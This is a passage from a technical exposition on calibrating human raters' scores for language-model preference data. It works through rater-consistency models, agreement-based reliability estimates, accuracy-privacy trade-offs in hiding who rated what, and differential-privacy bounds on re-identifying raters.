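What remains is a difference in consistency. If the noise in a rater's scores follows a normal distribution, the probability that A scores above B depends on the reward gap multiplied by slope / noise, where noise means its typical size. A rater who squeezes every score into the range from 40 to 60, but does so precisely, makes perfectly good choices. A rater who uses the whole scale carelessly does not. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the logistic version of this idea, with one consistency parameter β for each rater:

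P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

A rater with β = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with β = −1 systematically prefers the worse response. For a reward gap of 2, these raters choose the better response 88%, 50% and 12% of the time.

Pooling such raters distorts the rewards. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 2. If half of the raters have β = 1 and half pick at random, the better response wins 69% of the time, and a standard reward model estimates the gap as 0.8. If every pair had the same mixture of raters, all the gaps would shrink, but the ranking would probably stay the same. If careless raters judged most of the pairs on one topic, the reward model would understate differences on that topic only.

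Shejole and colleagues estimate the rewards and each rater's consistency parameter β together, without test questions that have known answers. They alternate between updating the βs from the current rewards and the rewards from the current βs. Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choices, so doubling every reward and halving every β fits the data equally well. They therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, by the widest margin when there were many spammers. A single β per rater assumes that the rater is equally consistent on every subject, a limitation that the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

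In Crowd-BT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues use for comparison, an unreliable rater makes a Bradley-Terry choice and then reports the opposite with a fixed probability. Randomised response flips labels in the same way, so a developer who doesn't know that a rater's device is using it could mistake a careful rater for a careless one.

### What rankings lose

Choices and rankings discard the strength of preference that scores record. A rater who gives two responses 90 and 30 has expressed a much stronger preference than one who gives 61 and 60, but both become "A over B". Kirk and colleagues chose scores for PRISM partly for this reason, and partly because scores can be converted into a ranking but can't be recovered from one. They accepted that scores are harder to compare between people.

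The extra detail in scores can matter. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to judge four language models. They had trained one model on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings and adapted another to each participant's own. Rankings showed no significant difference between these two, but scores from 0 to 100 put the personalised model ahead by 1.46 points. This small but detectable advantage was the entire benefit to participants of a model that used their IDs.

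Scores don't always convert reliably into rankings. When the PRISM-X participants both scored and ranked the same four models, they gave their highest score to the model they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments with crowd workers that converting scores into comparisons usually produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly. For quick labelling work, a developer who only needs to know which response is better should therefore ask raters to compare them directly.

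Scores have a clearer advantage when each rater sees only one item, because a ranking of one item is empty. Wang and Shah consider two reviewers, each randomly assigned one of two papers, whose scoring habits are unknown and may be arbitrarily distorted. They prove that no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of habits, but that a randomised rule can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

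(1 + w(d)) / 2,

where d is the difference between the scores and w is any function that rises with d from 0 towards 1, such as d / (1 + d).

Of the two raters from the start, one is two points too strict and the other is one point too lenient. Each scores one of two responses, A with a true quality of 7 and B with a true quality of 5. If the strict rater gets A, the scores are 5 for A and 6 for B, and the rule picks A 25% of the time. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 8 and 3, and the rule picks A 92% of the time. The average over the two assignments is 58%. The rule works because the difference in quality widens the gap between the scores in one assignment and narrows it in the other, so a wide gap is better evidence than a narrow one.

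This rule ignores who scored what, so announcing its winner reveals nothing about who gave each score beyond what the scores already show. But its 58% success rate is modest compared with the 100% that an organiser who knew the assignment and both raters' habits would achieve.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several raters judge the same items, an organiser can estimate each rater's reliability without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the rater gives each label for each possible true label. For example, a rater who avoids committing to a preference has high probabilities in the column for ties.

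A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose raters X, Y and Z judge many of the same pairs, make their mistakes independently, and are each equally accurate whichever response is better. If X is right with probability p and Y with probability q, they agree in a share of cases for which

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Say X agrees with Y 58% of the time and with Z 58% of the time, while Y and Z agree 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve X and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is the probability that X is right, so X is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for Y and Z. This assumes that the raters are right more often than wrong, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three reversed their answers. Distinguishing 52% from 50% also takes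 thousands of shared pairs, so in practice organisers combine evidence from many raters.

Once the organiser has these figures, a minority of raters can outweigh the majority. If X prefers A while Y and Z prefer B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1.

The full method repeatedly uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true label, then re-estimates every rater's matrix using those probabilities as weights. This can settle on a poor solution, but *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) gives a way to choose a starting point from which the method provably comes close to the best achievable error rate. The model also assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, so raters who drift as they tire or gain experience will violate this assumption.

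*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to preference labels with three options: A, B or a tie. It averages the diagonal of each rater's matrix to get a reliability score. A pair gets more weight in training when its reliable raters agree, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 split. An evenly divided pair still gets a weight of one half.

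Measuring reliability by agreement with other people is a problem for subjective questions. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a group targeted by an offensive text often disagree with the majority and may understand the text better. If the pool includes few of them, the Dawid-Skene method can treat their judgements as errors. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary, not meant to impose one correct answer, but a developer who trains on it would still give those few raters less influence.

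### The link that calibration needs

All of these estimates of a rater's habits (an offset and slope, a β or a confusion matrix) require several labels known to come from the same person. The Dawid-Skene method also requires other raters to have judged the same items. None of these methods requires the rater's name, because a pseudonym is enough to link the labels.

Some approaches still link raters to their labels, but do so elsewhere. In Ding and colleagues' setting, the reviewers' known habits come from other conferences, so somebody has tracked those reviewers from one conference to the next. Many platforms test raters on questions with known answers, but the organiser can use a test result for calibration only if they can connect it to the rater's other labels.

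A comparison stores two judgements by one person as a single label, which is the smallest useful link between them. An organiser can get a similar effect with scores. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, and subtracting the average of those scores from each one cancels the rater's offset. The organiser could then delete the ID and still know how strongly the person preferred one response to another, but not whether the responses were all good or all terrible.

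When calibration needs a longer link, the link doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose the rater who gives 200 labels under ten pseudonyms, 20 under each, is giving scores. In the example above, the typical error in the offset rises from 1.6 points when all 200 scores are linked to 4.6 when they are linked in batches of 20. That is still less than half the 10-point error without individual calibration, and even batches of six reduce the error to 6.8.

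Short batches protect ordinary raters better than unusual ones. Someone who scores 30 points below everyone else will produce ten batches with very low offsets, and an observer who sees the fitted constants could guess that those batches came from the same person. Adding noise to the constants would make this harder but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

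## Publishing a calibrated decision without revealing the rater

Ding and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a conference loses in its decisions by hiding which reviewer scored which paper. They used the smallest possible case, in which two reviewers with known scoring habits each score one of two papers and the conference accepts one.

### Two reviewers and two papers

In the model, each paper's quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The conference assigns the reviewers at random, with both possible assignments equally likely. Each reviewer turns quality into a score through their own calibration function, which can be any increasing function, and the score may also include random noise. The conference already knows both functions.

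The scores are public, as in the open review process used by the machine-learning conference ICLR. A Bayesian adversary who sees the scores and knows both functions tries to guess the assignment. The conference's error is the probability that it accepts the worse paper. The frontier shows the highest adversary error the conference can achieve for each level of its own error.

Suppose a strict reviewer scores every paper one point below its quality and a lenient reviewer scores every paper one point above it, with no noise. Paper 1 gets a score of 0 and paper 2 gets 0.5. If the strict reviewer scored paper 1 and the lenient reviewer scored paper 2, the qualities are 1 and −0.5, so paper 1 is better. If the reviewers were swapped, the qualities are −1 and 1.5, so paper 2 is better. Exact calibration always picks the better paper here, but its choice reveals which reviewer scored which paper.

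### Why swapping the reviewers is enough

The conference has to randomise, and a procedure for doing so sets a probability of accepting paper 1 for each pair of scores and each assignment of reviewers to papers. Ding and colleagues prove that the conference can do just as well if its only randomness is to calibrate some of the time as if the two reviewers had swapped papers.

In the first of the proof's two cases, a swap would change the winner, as in the example, and this method can produce any acceptance probabilities. Suppose the conference wants to accept paper 1 with probability 70% when the strict reviewer scored it and 40% when the lenient reviewer did. It uses the true assignment 70% of the time in the first situation and 60% of the time in the second.

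If a swap would not change the winner, the method always accepts that paper. A more general procedure could sometimes accept the other paper, but this would add mistakes without protecting anyone, because the adversary could still ignore the decision and guess from the scores.

### The frontier without noise

Let u be the probability density of the two scores if the strict reviewer scored paper 1, and v the density if the lenient reviewer did. An adversary who has seen only the scores gives the two assignments probabilities of u / (u + v) and v / (u + v), names the more probable one, and is wrong with probability

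c = min(u, v) / (u + v).

This is the ceiling on the adversary's error, because no decision can make the adversary do worse than ignoring it. The frontier then takes one of two forms, with the conference's error given first:

- If the same paper wins under both assignments, the frontier is the single point (0, c). The conference accepts that paper, makes no mistake and reveals nothing beyond the scores.
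- If the two assignments give different winners, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 0) to (c, c). Its slope is 1, so each percentage point of adversary error costs the conference one percentage point of its own.

The slope is 1 because, in the second case, knowing which paper is better amounts to knowing who reviewed which. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2017) study the general problem of publishing something that helps people guess a useful fact but not a related secret, in *Privacy-Aware Guessing Efficiency*. They prove that the trade-off is always made of straight line segments, and that it is a single line when the fact and the secret each have two possible values. When the fact and the secret are the same, their formula also gives a slope of 1.

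In the example, the strict reviewer's scores centre on −1 and the lenient reviewer's on 1. If the strict reviewer scored paper 1, the scores of 0 and 0.5 lie 1 and 0.5 away from those centres. Under the other assignment the distances are 1 and 1.5. The normal density is proportional to e^(−distance² / 2), so

u / v = e^(−(1² + 0.5²) / 2) / e^(−(1² + 1.5²) / 2) = e^1 = 2.72.

Given the scores alone, there is therefore a 73.1% chance that the strict reviewer scored paper 1. The ceiling is 0.269, and the frontier runs from (0, 0) to (0.269, 0.269).

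When two reviewers differ only in their offsets, log(u / v) equals the difference between the offsets times the gap between the scores, or 2 × 0.5 here. This shows how the conflict changes with the gap.

| Gap between the scores | Probability that the strict reviewer gave the lower score | Ceiling on adversary error | Conference error needed to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
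| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

Accuracy and privacy conflict most when the two papers' scores are nearly tied. The scores then reveal almost nothing about which reviewer scored which paper, so the reviewers have the most privacy to lose, and the conference can protect it fully only by choosing between the papers with a coin toss. Once the gap between the scores reaches 2, the conflict disappears because calibration can't change which paper has the higher score, but by then the scores have practically identified the reviewers.

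Past the ceiling, the conference loses accuracy without gaining privacy. In the example, the adversary's error stays at 27% as the conference's error rises from 27% towards 73%. Above 73%, the adversary's error falls, because a conference that nearly always accepts the worse paper is as informative as one that nearly always accepts the better one.

### Randomised response on the same line

Ordinary randomised response would swap the reviewers with a probability that depends only on ε, not on the scores. In the example, the conference makes a mistake exactly when it swaps them.

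| ε | Conference error | Adversary error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 26.9% |

For ε of 1 or more, randomised response lies on the frontier. Lowering ε below 1 reduces accuracy without raising this adversary's error rate. At ε = 0.5, for example, accepting paper 2 shifts the odds by a factor of 1.65, which is too little to overturn odds of 2.72 to 1. The adversary therefore names the same assignment whatever the conference decides. A smaller ε would still limit how much more confident the adversary becomes, which the error rate doesn't measure.

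#### Different coins, same errors

The conference can reach the same point on the line in several ways. Let q₁ be the probability of using the true assignment when the strict reviewer scored paper 1, and q₂ the probability when the lenient reviewer did. When the two assignments give different winners, the conference's error is

(u(1 − q₁) + v(1 − q₂)) / (u + v),

and Ding and colleagues allow any q₁ and q₂ that give the error the conference is willing to accept, up to the ceiling. Suppose it will accept 10% in the example. It could set both probabilities to 0.9, which is randomised response with ε = 2.2. Or it could set q₁ to 1 and q₂ to 0.63, and so swap the reviewers only when the lenient reviewer scored paper 1. The optimal method that Asoodeh and colleagues derive for two-valued problems is of this second kind, since it randomises only one of the two values.

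Both settings give an adversary error of 10%, but they protect the reviewers very differently. If the conference accepts paper 2 under the first setting, the adversary becomes 77% sure that the lenient reviewer scored paper 1. Under the second setting, the conference accepts paper 2 only when the lenient reviewer scored paper 1, so the adversary becomes certain. The conference accepts paper 2 17% of the time under this setting.

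At the ceiling, the conference can always accept paper 1 (q₁ = 1, q₂ = 0) without using a coin. The errors are 26.9% for both sides, the same as randomised response at ε = 1, but the decision no longer depends on the assignment, so it reveals nothing beyond the scores. Paper 1 has the lower score, but when the gap between the scores is smaller than the difference between the offsets, the lower score probably came from the strict reviewer and belongs to the better paper.

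#### Why the procedure is not differentially private

Ding and colleagues warn about data-dependent swapping probabilities, and the 10% example shows one way these can violate differential privacy. With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0.63, the probability of accepting paper 2 is 0 under one assignment and 0.63 under the other, so no finite ε bounds their ratio.

Equal probabilities avoid that problem but still don't give a single ε for all pairs of scores. If the conference reaches the ceiling for every pair using q₁ = q₂, the effective ε is the absolute value of log(u / v). That is 0 for a tie, 1 in the example and almost 4 for a gap just under 2, and it could be higher for reviewers who differ more. The procedure does guarantee the adversary's error at each pair of scores.

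If the scores are public, a small change would provide both guarantees. This is an inference from the model, not something Ding and colleagues propose. The conference applies randomised response to the assignment at a fixed ε. If the scores alone give the more probable assignment log-odds smaller than ε, the conference accepts the paper that is better under the randomised assignment. Otherwise, it accepts the paper that is better under the more probable assignment. The decision depends on the true assignment only through the randomised copy, so by post-processing it is ε-differentially private with respect to the assignment. It also lies on the noiseless frontier for every pair of scores.

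### What this costs on average

Ding and colleagues give a procedure that uses a single coin toss for a conference that cares more about its average error over all pairs of scores than its error on any one pair. Let ζ be the conference's average error if it lets its error reach the ceiling for every pair. To keep its average error at a lower value E, the conference tosses a coin that lands heads with probability E / ζ. On heads it lets its error reach the ceiling, and on tails it calibrates exactly. The adversary's average error is then E plus a constant, which is the adversary's average error when the conference always calibrates exactly. The constant comes from the pairs of scores where the same paper wins under both assignments.

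They have no general formula for these averages, but the calculation is short with pure offsets and no noise. For offsets of −1 and +1, the two assignments give different winners for almost exactly half of all pairs, and ζ is 7.6%.

| Rule | Conference error | Adversary error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the higher score | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Use the scores and known offsets, ignore the assignment | 7.6% | 7.9% |
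| Randomised response at ε = 1, always followed | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Randomised response at ε = 1, overruled by clearer scores | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Exact calibration | 0% | 0.2% |

The second rule removes most of the conference's mistakes without looking at who reviewed what, so its decisions reveal nothing new about the assignment. Always following randomised response at ε = 1 is worse for both the conference and the reviewers. In this example, randomised response needs an ε of about 1.7 to match the accuracy of ignoring the assignment.

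This works so well only because the reviewers differ so much that the adversary can identify the right assignment from the scores 92% of the time, before the conference decides anything. With milder offsets of −0.25 and +0.25, accepting the higher score is wrong 13.8% of the time, and the best rule that ignores the assignment is wrong 12.2% of the time. Exact calibration removes all of these mistakes but reduces the adversary's error from 36% to 24%, so when reviewers differ only a little, the organiser has to choose between more accurate decisions and better hiding the assignment.

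### What noise changes

Noise makes some mistakes unavoidable. Ding and colleagues treat the case where each reviewer's calibration function is a straight line with slope a and offset b, and both reviewers add normal noise with the same known variance σ². The conference's best estimate of a paper's quality is then

a × (score − b) / (a² + σ²),

which pulls noisy scores towards the average quality of 0. The conference compares the two estimates under each assignment, but even the true assignment leaves some chance that the apparently worse paper is better.

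If both assignments favour the same paper, the frontier is still a single point, but the conference's error is now above 0. If they favour different papers, the frontier is still a straight line, but it starts to the right of the origin and usually rises more steeply. Swapping the reviewers adds less error when the conference is unsure. If the conference is 77% sure that one paper is better, choosing the other raises its error from 23% to 77%, an increase of 54 percentage points, compared with 100 if it were certain.

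In the example with noise of variance 1, as large as the variation in quality, the scores of 0 and 0.5 give these figures:

| | If the strict reviewer scored paper 1 | If the lenient reviewer scored paper 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, given the scores | 62% | 38% |
| Favoured paper | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
| Probability that the favoured paper is better | 77% | 89% |

The frontier now runs from (0.181, 0) to (0.387, 0.378), with a slope of 1.83. Noise makes the scores less revealing, so the adversary's maximum error rises from 27% to 38%. The conference can no longer get its error below 18%, however much it reveals. If it sets a lower target, the procedure marks that target as unattainable.

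To move up the line with the least added conference error, the optimal procedure swaps only under the assignment that leaves the conference less sure, which here is when the strict reviewer scored paper 1. Ordinary randomised response also swaps under the other assignment, where each swap adds more error, so it falls below the frontier. It reaches the ceiling at a conference error of 42%, compared with 39% for the optimal procedure.

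But the optimal procedure sometimes reveals the assignment. At the ceiling, it accepts paper 1 in 24% of cases, and only when the strict reviewer scored it, so the adversary can then be certain who reviewed which paper. Accepting paper 2 leaves the odds exactly even. On average, the adversary is still wrong 38% of the time, no less than before the decision. Asoodeh and colleagues note that an output can leave the overall chance of guessing a secret unchanged and still depend on the secret, unless all the secret's values were equally likely beforehand. A conference that wants to rule out such certainty needs a limit on ε as well as a target for the adversary's error.

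### From two reviewers to a pool of raters

When the model is applied to language models, the papers become two responses to one prompt, the reviewers become raters who each score one response, and the accepted paper becomes the response that the developer treats as better. The data in *HelpSteer* (2023) come fairly close to this, because raters scored each response from 0 to 4 independently of the other responses to the same prompt.

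Many preference datasets differ from the model at the first step because each rater compares both responses to a prompt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters did this for each prompt. A rater's offset applies equally to both responses and cancels, so swapping two raters would not change which response an offset correction favours. The model matters when raters score responses separately, or when they compare responses and the organiser gives more weight to consistent raters.

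#### Known constants

Conferences could in principle learn a reviewer's habits from past reviews, but even there the idea is mostly a proposal. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) suggests calibration profiles for reviewers with enough history, adjusted for the papers they were assigned. According to the paper, such profiles can't fix differences in standards between research areas. A pool of raters who judge both poetry and code would have the same problem.

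Knowing the constants can make the ranking much more accurate. Ding and colleagues simulated 100 reviewers and 100 papers, with three reviews per paper and no privacy protection. They compared the true ranking of the papers with rankings based on uncorrected scores, scores standardised within each reviewer, and scores corrected with the reviewers' true constants. Standardising reduced the error, and using the true constants made it several times smaller still. An organiser who has to estimate the constants from a few linked labels would get an error between those two.

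Estimated constants also make the frontier less exact. If the organiser has the wrong offset for a rater, the calibrated decision contains errors that are not included in the model. An adversary who knows the rater personally might even have a better estimate of the rater's strictness than the organiser.

#### One label each

A rater usually gives many labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater. If an adversary can tell that one person scored the first response in many pairs, every calibrated decision about those pairs adds evidence about the same secret. The frontier does not account for this accumulation, but composition does, provided that each decision has a finite ε. With q₁ = 1, a single unlucky decision would expose the rater's whole batch.

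#### Two people

With thousands of raters, an adversary has far more candidates and must do more than choose between two assignments to find the best guess. Bounding the chance that the adversary names the right rater therefore takes a separate calculation. Asoodeh and colleagues show that with more possible values, the frontier between accuracy and privacy can bend, so the accuracy gained for a given loss of privacy can vary.

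Calibration also matters less when several raters score each response. In the earlier PRISM example, raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a different rater scores each response, the offsets typically shift the difference between two responses' scores by 14 points. If a separate group of 25 raters scores each response and the organiser averages their scores, the typical shift falls to 2.8 points. Calibration then changes fewer decisions, and each decision reveals less about any one rater.

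Some organisers remove unusual scores without estimating any constants. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five raters judged each sample, and the developers kept the three judgements that agreed most. This removes many of the scores that calibration would have corrected, but it can also remove a sound judgement from a rater who noticed something the others missed.

The model also assumes that the adversary has no outside information about the assignment. If work schedules already put the odds at 9 to 1 that the strict rater scored the first response, the odds after seeing the scores in the noiseless example would be 24 to 1, and the ceiling would drop from 27% to 4%.

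#### Public scores

Some research datasets publish raw scores. *Artificial Hivemind*, for example, comes with 25 scores for each of 750 responses. But a developer who trains a reward model doesn't need to publish its raw scores, and this is probably the most useful difference from open review.

Randomised decisions may also be easier to accept for preference labels than for conference papers. A conference that knowingly takes the worse paper to protect a reviewer harms a particular author, though Ding and colleagues point to funders that already draw lots for borderline grants. One wrong label among thousands has no particular victim, and a developer can correct for a known rate of such errors in training.

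### Hiding the raw scores

Ding and colleagues mention hidden scores in a footnote. Their guarantees still hold then, but their procedure may lose more accuracy than necessary. They don't develop the point, and the argument that follows is reasoning from their model, not a published result.

Without noise, a correctly calibrated score equals the quality of the response, so it doesn't depend on who gave it. In the example, the organiser can publish the corrected scores of 1 and −0.5 without the raw ones and make no mistakes. The adversary would identify the raters correctly only half the time, because two raters with any habits could have produced those scores. Announcing only the winner would be just as safe. But if the raw scores are public, exact calibration exposes the raters.

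This protection depends on keeping the raw scores secret permanently. If a dataset lists both raw and corrected scores, anyone can subtract one from the other to get the offset of any rater with a slope of 1, and that offset works as an ID. Raters also know their own raw scores, so a rater who gave a 5 and later sees it corrected to a 7 learns that the organiser considers them two points too strict.

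Noise can also help identify a rater. Dividing a score by the rater's slope also divides its noise, so a rater with a slope of 0.5 ends up with twice as much noise as a rater with a slope of 1. An adversary who can link many corrected scores to one person could recognise the wider spread. The organiser could add noise to the scores of raters with less noise until the spreads match, but this would make those scores less accurate.

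#### The fingerprint of whole-number ratings

Real rating forms usually collect whole numbers, and correcting them creates a more serious leak. Suppose one rater has an offset of −1.3 and another +0.4, both with a slope of 1. The first rater's corrected scores are whole numbers plus 1.3, such as 5.3 and 6.3. The second rater's are whole numbers minus 0.4, such as 5.6 and 6.6. A single corrected score of 6.3 identifies the first rater with certainty.

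An adversary can group the published scores by rater without knowing the constants, by sorting them by their decimals. This undoes the removal of IDs. Offsets to four decimal places allow 10,000 possible endings. If these were spread evenly over a pool of 3,603 raters, about 70% of the raters would have a unique ending. Slopes make the pattern more distinctive because they also change the spacing between scores. With a slope of 0.8 and an offset of 1, scores of 5, 6 and 7 become 5, 6.25 and 7.5.

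Similar problems occur in software for differential privacy. In *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics*, Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2013) give an example in which a computer generates random noise and multiplies it by a power of two to make it large enough. The scaled noise always ends in zeros in binary, so adding it to the true answer leaves the answer's last binary digits unchanged, and an observer can read them. Similarly, if an organiser added whole-number noise to a corrected score of 6.3, the published score would still end in .3.

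Noise with many decimals can also fail to hide the true value. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) exploited the fact that computers store numbers close to 0 more finely than numbers close to 1. Adding noise to a true value of 0 can therefore produce outputs that are impossible when the true value is 1. In three open-source privacy libraries, about 25% of outputs at ε = 1 ruled out one of the two values.

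#### Rounding, clipping and noise

The remedy is to make every rater's corrected scores fall on the same set of values. Haney and colleagues propose a method equivalent to sampling the exact noisy value and then rounding it to a number the computer can store. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) describes another solution, drawing the noise from a discrete distribution. For ratings, the organiser can round each corrected score to the nearest whole number. On a ten-point scale this adds a typical error of about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the noise in most people's ratings.

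Rounding removes the decimals but may leave gaps between a rater's possible corrected scores. For a rater with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 3, correction turns scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 into 0, 2, 4 and 6. Every corrected score from this rater is even, so anyone who sees an odd one can rule the rater out. The organiser can fill the gaps by adding a random amount between −1 and 1 before rounding, a range as wide as the distance between this rater's possible values. A corrected score of 4 then becomes 3, 4 or 5.

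Corrected scores near the ends of the scale can also reveal the rater. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rater who is two points too strict has corrected scores from 3 to 12, and a rater who is one point too lenient has corrected scores from 0 to 9. Anything above 9 must come from the strict rater, and anything below 3 from the lenient one. Gazeau and colleagues combine rounding with truncation, and the organiser can do something similar by raising scores below 3 to 3 and lowering scores above 9 to 9. This loses differences among the best and worst responses, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

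None of these steps provides differential privacy. They give every rater the same set of possible scores, but the scores can still occur with different frequencies for different raters, and an adversary with enough linked labels could notice. A formal guarantee would require a lot of noise. Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater gave raw scores of 5 and 6. The corrected scores are 7 and 5 if the strict rater gave the 5, and 4 and 8 if the strict rater gave the 6. Each score changes by 3 points, or 6 in total, so the standard Laplace method at ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 8.5 points to each score on a ten-point scale. Keeping the raw scores secret would not reduce this noise, because differential privacy has to cover an adversary who already knows them.

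## Turning a privacy parameter into the chance of naming the rater

When a label has differential privacy, ε limits the chance that an adversary names the rater who gave it. The limit also depends on how many raters could have given the label and on how many labels the adversary can link to one person, so a rater told only that ε = 1 can't tell how likely they are to be identified. The frontier for two reviewers covers only two candidates, but ε also limits the chance in larger pools, and a developer may have thousands of raters.

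### A ceiling on the adversary's confidence

Suppose an adversary obtains a randomised label with no name on it and suspects rater X. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds on X afterwards = odds on X before × P(label | X) / P(label | someone else).

Under ε-differential privacy, every other rater would have produced a given label with at least e^−ε times rater X's probability, so seeing that one label can multiply the odds that X gave it by at most e^ε.

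If n raters are equally likely beforehand, the odds on X start at 1 to n − 1. If the adversary knows that k labels came from the same person, and each has its own random flip, together they can multiply the odds by up to e^(kε). Converting the odds back into a probability gives

P(X | labels) ≤ e^(kε) / (n − 1 + e^(kε)).

At ε = 1, the ceilings are:

| Linked labels | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 100,000 raters |
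|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 60% | 13% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 92% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96% | 18% |

Hiring more raters adds little protection once a rater's labels are linked. The ceiling on the chance of naming the rater reaches 50% when kε equals the natural logarithm of n − 1. At ε = 1, that takes about seven labels with 1,000 raters and 14 with a million. Halving ε doubles the number of labels a rater can give before the ceiling reaches 50%. If the organiser protects all of a rater's labels together, the total ε replaces kε and the ceiling no longer rises with k.

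#### Why the ceiling is not a prediction

These figures are upper limits, and a typical adversary would do much worse. Suppose one rater always picks the longer response and the other 999 never do. At ε = 1, the adversary reaches 96% certainty after ten labels only if none of that rater's choices is flipped, which happens 4.4% of the time. In a typical batch, three of the ten are flipped. They cancel three of the seven unflipped labels, so the odds rise by a factor of e^4, or 55, and the adversary is only 5% sure.

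Real habits are also less extreme. Suppose the unusual rater picks the longer response 90% of the time and everyone else picks it 10% of the time. If seven out of ten reports favor the longer response, the adversary is about 2% sure that they came from the unusual rater.

The ceiling also covers only the randomised labels, not other clues such as comments or an assignment log.

### When some raters are likelier than others

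An adversary rarely considers a whole pool equally likely. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a version of the ceiling for any starting probability:

P(correct | output) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1 / prior).

With a prior of 1/n, this reduces to the formula above for one label. If a shift rota narrows the candidates from 1,000 to five, the maximum chance of naming the rater at ε = 1 rises from 0.27% to 40%. At the same ε, if one rater gives a tenth of all the labels, an adversary who sees a single label can be up to 23% sure that it came from that rater.

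Swanberg and colleagues show that the protection a secret needs depends heavily on the prior. They measure an adversary's advantage as (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior), the share of the remaining uncertainty that the output removes. To keep this below 5%, ε can be as high as 17.8 for a randomly chosen nine-digit number, because an adversary has almost no chance of guessing it beforehand. For the most common nine-digit password, ε can be no higher than 0.25. A rater whom colleagues already suspect also needs a lower ε, because the prior is higher.

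#### When the ceiling is exact

No general formula could give a lower ceiling, because randomised response reaches this one when it reports the rater's name instead of a choice. It gives the true name with probability e^ε / (n − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the other names at random. If all the raters are equally likely beforehand, the adversary's best guess is the reported name, and the probability that this guess is correct equals the ceiling.

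Swanberg and colleagues prove that the bound remains exact for randomised response as long as no candidate starts out more than e^ε times as likely as another. Above that ratio, the adversary sometimes does better by ignoring the report, as in the earlier example where 95% of people prefer response A. The bound is then exact only after a report of A, which leaves the adversary 98% sure that the rater prefers A.

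They also tested the bounds by training GPT-2, a small language model, with differential privacy on 100 planted secrets, each with ten possible values, and trying to recover them. For uniformly random secrets, the bound almost matched the success rate of an idealised attack that makes the best possible use of the noisy training signal. For secrets distributed like passwords or names, the bound somewhat overstated the risk. The practical attack, which used only the finished model, was much less successful than the idealised one, especially at ε = 10. A better attack could close that gap, so the gap isn't reliable protection.

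### Hiding a label in a crowd

The ceiling assumes that labels reach the adversary without names, and shuffling is one way to ensure this. Each rater's device randomises a label and sends it to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary removes the sender's details, waits until it has everyone's labels, and passes them on in random order.

Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, calculated how well an adversary can identify one rater's label among the shuffled labels. Their adversary knows how likely each rater is to send each label and makes the best possible guess. If n raters send one label each through an ε-private randomiser, the guess is correct with probability at most e^ε / n. For 1,000 raters at ε = 1, this limit is 0.27%, compared with 0.1% from picking at random.

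The proof counts the labels that an adversary cannot tell apart from the target's. Because the randomiser is ε-private, each other rater's label can be treated as a draw from a mixture. With probability e^−ε it comes from exactly the same distribution as the target's label, and otherwise it comes from some other distribution. Su and colleagues then suppose that the adversary is told which labels came from other distributions. Even so, the adversary can only pick at random from the labels that remain, which include the target's. At ε = 1, about 370 labels remain on average in a pool of 1,000.

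The bound is lower for raters whose choices are hard to predict. With randomised response that keeps the true label 75% of the time, the adversary's chance of naming the rater is at most 3 / n if the adversary knows the rater's true choice, and at most 2 / n if the adversary considers both choices equally likely.

Shuffling without randomisation can fail completely. Su and colleagues give the example of an anonymous vote in which everyone knows that one voter will choose A or B and that nobody else will. Mixing the ballots does not hide that voter's ballot. The same problem arises for a rater whose preference is unique and well known, or whose label carries an item number that no other rater's label has.

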